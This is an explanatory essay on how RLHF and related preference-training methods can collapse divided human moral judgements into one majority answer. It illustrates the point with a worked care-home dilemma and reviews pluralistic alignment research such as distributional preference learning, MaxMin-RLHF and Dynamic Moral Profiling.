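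The main argument for simulated jurors is scale. Gordon and colleagues noted in 2022 that classifiers already made the vast majority of Facebook's moderation decisions, and no panel of volunteers could review them all. A jury of predicted judgements that the platform publishes may well be better than a classifier that follows an unexamined majority. But a platform could also point to its simulated Black or religious jurors as a reason not to consult Black or religious users.

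Fleisig, Abebe and Klein say predictions should support wider participation, not replace it. They suggest using predictions to find posts on which a particular community's judgement is missing, then collecting more labels from its members or letting them decide. A forum that followed this advice would ask actual church members and former members about the church post, and they could also tell the moderators if the three groups were the wrong ones.

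## Language models that serve people with different moral views

When someone asks a chatbot for moral advice, it can describe several views, argue for one, or say that people disagree, whereas a forum's filter can only keep or remove a post. How the chatbot responds depends partly on how its developers trained it. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These comparisons are also labels, and training on them can suppress a minority view even if developers keep every comparison.

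### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose a user asks, "My father can't live alone any more. Would it be wrong to move him into a care home so that I can keep my job?" Answer A is that the move is acceptable, and answer B is that the user should look after their father at home. When annotators compare the two, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B.

Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

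P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Fitting the reward model to the annotators' choices gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At this stage, anyone can still recover the 60–40 split from the two scores.

The loss comes in the next step, when developers tune the language model to earn high rewards. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the set of probabilities with which the model gave each answer beforehand. The tuned policy π maximises

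average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β is the penalty weight. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With a weight of β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave the two answers equally often before tuning gives A about 98% of the time afterward.

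| Penalty weight β | A's final share if it started at 50% | If it started at 20% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 37% |

A penalty weight of 1 restores the 60–40 split only if the model starts out giving the two answers equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that real models don't start this way. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1. This uneven start would distort the split even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer.

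Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the best policy proportional to e^r(y) regardless of the starting model. On a small model this produced largely meaningless text, probably because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the bonus rewarded them too. They then limited the bonus to answers that the starting model already found fairly likely. This only partly corrected the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, with the divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B. The limited bonus also does little for a view that the starting model hardly ever expresses.

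Even after a perfect repair, each user would get A or B by chance, and a person who asks once about their father would not know that the model gives four in ten users the opposite answer.

### Hidden differences between annotators

RLHF doesn't always favour the majority's choice when there are more than two answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

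A third answer, C, is that putting a parent in a care home is always wrong. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: the move is acceptable | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B: look after him at home | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C: care homes are always wrong | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

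B now earns the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the model started out equally likely to give each answer and the penalty weight were 0.1, the tuned model would give B about 95% of the time. Including C reversed the outcome, even though it was nobody's favourite answer. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would win again. This gives them an incentive to misreport their preferences, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about.

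Comparisons also leave out how much the answer matters to each person. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that the information takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives ten to each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm, 200 units against 80, but 80 of the 100 students would choose the answer that omits it.

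Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They caution that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In their theory, the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if annotators' differences act like the same random noise on every answer. Moral disagreement rarely looks like that, because some answers divide people far more than others.

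Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on chatbot answers that annotators had compared, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, a drop that revealed a hidden disagreement in the data.

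They then judged answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. The same caution could backfire on moral questions by ranking a vague answer that nobody minds above A and B, which each displease many people. A wide range of scores, like a soft label, also doesn't show who disagrees.

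Researchers still dispute how badly RLHF combines people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a work whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Learning several reward functions

If one reward model mixes incompatible preferences, developers can train several. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with two reward models and assign each annotator to whichever better predicts that person's choices. They retrain each reward model on its own annotators, reassign everybody, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then they tune one language model, improving it at each step for the group it currently serves worst.

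In the tests, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. A language model tuned with two reward models gave answers that beat the untuned model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60% by the other's. Tuning with a single reward model trained on equal groups gave win rates of 56% and 52%.

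That second gap may be partly chance, because the test used 50 prompts. GPT-4 also simulated all the annotators, following instructions that gave each group its own preferences. Real people with different moral views don't fall into such distinct groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead looks for models that can't serve one group better without serving another worse. On the care-home question, a model that always gives A meets this condition, and so does one that always gives B. The condition excludes models that are needlessly bad for everyone, but it doesn't settle a real conflict. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward to individual users instead of averaging over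 them. This avoids choosing between groups as long as each user can have a different answer.

### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Before choosing a method, developers need to decide what it means for a model to serve people with different values. Researchers call this goal pluralistic alignment, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of it.

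| Aim | What the model does | Reply to the care-home question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | "Some people think children owe their parents care at home. Others think a good care home can fulfil that duty. Many would ask what your father wants." |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies | Asked to put duties to parents first: "Keep him at home if you can, even if your career suffers." |
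| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If 60% of the population accepts the move, it tells 60 users in 100 that it is acceptable and 40 that it isn't. |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customised tools, and distributional pluralism for simulating how a population would answer a survey.

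They acknowledge that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three. If 10% of people hold a reasonable view, an Overton model includes it in every reply, while a distributional model gives it to 10% of users. If 3% hold a hateful view, an Overton model should leave it out, but a distributional model will express it to 3% of users unless its developers add a limit. A steered model deliberately leaves out reasonable views.

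Steering a model towards a group's view raises a further conflict over what that view is. A user who asks for a Catholic view of the care-home question could want the Church's teaching, the most common opinion among Catholics, or the range of opinions that Catholics hold. A model can give whichever of these the user specifies, but most people will only ask whether they are doing something wrong, so somebody has to choose which answer the model gives by default.

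The Overton aim also requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On moral questions, answers will mostly qualify or fail on the second test, which can exclude a small minority's view much as a vote does. If the threshold for agreement is too low, however, a model presents a fringe opinion as if it had equal support. Stating how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues note that language models do this poorly.

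*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that ordinary training is compatible with the Overton aim, since long chatbot replies often contain a few perspectives. In 2024, Feng and colleagues built a system specifically for this aim, with one main model, several models that represent communities, and another that summarises their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to cover the range of views by itself.

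The usual final stage of training seems to work against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this stage, using survey questions put to people in Japan, the United States and Germany. In every comparison, the finished model's answers were further from the public's. For the larger Llama 2 model and American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical distributions. They call these findings initial, and the models are old, but one would expect a change in this direction from the formula for the tuned policy.

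### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested the distributional aim on moral judgements. The researchers collected posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that also supplied the *Scruples* anecdotes, along with the verdicts and reasons in users' replies. Models may have memorised discussions from this forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's jargon. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma on average.

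Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The gap is the difference between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of times the model did. If 60% of people accept the care-home move and the model accepts it every time, the gap is 0.40.

The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, which came from OpenAI, though an appendix table gives 0.23 for one of them, o1. It was 0.22 for a panel that drew its answers from all ten models. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't help. When people largely agreed, the models matched them well. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel, because models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

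Sampling noise explains some of any gap, but not gaps this large. On an evenly split dilemma, a program that tossed a coin 32 times would typically have a gap of about 0.1, smaller than that of any model here. This shows how one-sided the models were, and also that matching an even split takes little moral understanding.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, then grouped these into 60 categories. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

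The difference is large, but the comparison favours people. A crowd of strangers will mention more values than any one of them would, and the models were told to explain themselves concisely. A fairer test of a single model's narrowness would compare it with one person answering many dilemmas.

The setting limits the results too. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public and, as with *Scruples*, they chose which posts to judge. They also judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings, so a detail missing from a retelling could have changed a verdict. The posts that passed the filter may also be unusual for the forum.

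### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues gave the models values to reason from, in a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling.

1. Count how often people's explanations mention each of the 60 values.
2. Estimate a separate set of frequencies for each topic, such as family or work. A statistical prior, the Dirichlet distribution, keeps these fairly close to the overall frequencies.
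3. For every answer the model has to give, draw a profile from the topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma by it.

For the care-home question, one profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, care 0.3 and harmony 0.2, while another gives most of its weight to freedom. Different profiles lead to different verdicts, so the answers vary more. The average gap was 22 percentage points with the panel and 8 with the profiles, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. The top ten values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles built from moral foundations brought no improvement, perhaps because six broad concerns are too coarse to guide a verdict.

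The size of the gain needs checking. On the most contested dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5, but with 32 independent answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points through chance. Those dilemmas may have had many more judgements than average, or the answers may have varied less than independent draws would, which could explain the smaller gap. Russo and colleagues also calculated the overall value frequencies from all the explanations in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas on which they tested the method. The profiles contain no verdicts, so this doesn't reveal the answers, but it leaves open how well the method would work for a different public.

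A user who asks once will also see a verdict based on only one profile. Russo and colleagues suggest that a reply combining several perspectives, as in Overton pluralism, may suit such users better.

### Newer models

The ten models included GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all of which their developers have since replaced. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, but related studies give some indication of what a repeat might find.

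Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and sampled 60 answers to each. For most developers, newer models kept to the moral rule more consistently than older ones, whereas an earlier study with the same kind of dilemma had found models more uncertain. If this also holds for Reddit dilemmas, the gap on contested cases may have grown. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and classed the responses to each scenario as for the rule, against it or divided. GPT-4o-mini matched people's category on 65% of these scenarios and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%, but 20 scenarios are too few for that difference to prove much.

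In a study by Machidon and colleagues, newer commercial models agreed with the human majority about as often as people agreed with each other. But people rarely disagreed in that study, so most cases were easy ones, the kind on which Russo and colleagues' older models had also done well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews repeats of the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Large models leaned the same way as people overall, but where people's answers were mixed, the models gave nearly the same answer every time.

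### Views missing from the data

Preference training can't add a view that the model never expresses, because the formula for the tuned policy multiplies each answer's starting probability, and zero stays zero. If the model starts by giving an answer once in 10,000 times, and 60% of annotators prefer it to the usual answer, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 raises its share to only about 0.6%. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has a similar weakness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the method's implied reward is undefined for answers with a starting probability of zero and unreliable for rare ones.

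Some gaps in the data are already visible. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' moral judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. It also describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. A paper in the NLPerspectives workshop programme tests how well models cover Serbian views on social and political topics.

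When a dataset lacks a moral view, asking a model to adopt that view won't solve the problem, because the model may have learned about it only from outsiders' descriptions. Somebody has to ask the people whose views may be missing, since the dataset alone doesn't show what it lacks.

### Staying consistent within one view

A model that adopts a moral view should apply it to new cases. If a user asks it to put duties to parents first, it might advise against moving the user's father to a care home, then encourage the same user to take a job abroad and leave him alone. Each reply could sound plausible by itself, but the second is inconsistent with the view the user asked for.

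Scoring only a model's verdicts can fail to show how it reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organisation's decision policy or only reproduced its results. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy were about equally accurate. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used a psychological scheme to sort models' responses into six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to abstract principle. The top two stages accounted for 86% of responses, roughly the reverse of the pattern among people. Some models gave reasons from these two stages but chose actions that fitted lower ones.

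When Sauter and Schirmer replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family, or made the benefits or the suffering more explicit, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more willing to break a rule. People shifted too, but they responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to explicit benefits. Whether such a shift is inconsistent depends on the moral view. Someone who believes in special duties to relatives should treat family differently, but a strict impartialist shouldn't. A test of consistency therefore has to start from what the view implies, then check verdicts and reasons against it across many cases.

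### Caricatures of minorities

Steering a model towards a community can repeat the majority effect within that community. If 60% of the members prefer answer B, and developers tune a model on the members' comparisons with a weight of 0.1, the model will give B as the community's answer about 98% of the time, and the view of the other 40% will almost disappear. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can stereotype people or "flatten" their views.

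The risk is serious because members of a group often disagree, as people from the same region did in D3CODE. Russo and colleagues' failed attempt to use personas suggests that naming a demographic group gives a model little useful information about moral judgement. However, the researchers compared the personas with Reddit users as a whole, not with each group.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of a group's answers, instead of comparing averages. This would catch a model that gives an answer 98% of the time when only 60% of the group agrees with it. But a model could match the group's verdicts and still invent crude reasons for them, so members of the group should also judge how the model explains their views.

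### Personal answers or shared standards

Personalisation adapts a model to one person's values instead of a group's, which avoids some caricature. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes personalisation as steerable pluralism. Developers can fit a reward function to each user, as Poddar and colleagues did, or put the user's past judgements in the prompt, as Sorensen and Choi did to predict annotators' labels.

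Developers can also adjust how a model judges without retraining it. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in models' internal activity that makes their verdicts more or less sensitive to context. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant might give more weight to relationships. The technique doesn't determine which setting is right, or whether users should control it.

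Sorensen and colleagues favour letting people steer models towards many perspectives within an acceptable range that would exclude hate speech, for example. The range is a shared standard, and people will disagree about its limits. Within that range, personalised advice, like a personal filter on a forum, works best when the matter mainly affects the user.

When a family is deciding whether to move a father into a care home, he has the most at stake, but the model will probably never hear from him. If his two children disagree, a personalised chatbot could tell one that the move is fine and the other that it is wrong. Each would then go into the argument with what looks like independent support. If the chatbot set out both views instead, neither child would gain that support, but each would learn what the other was likely to say.
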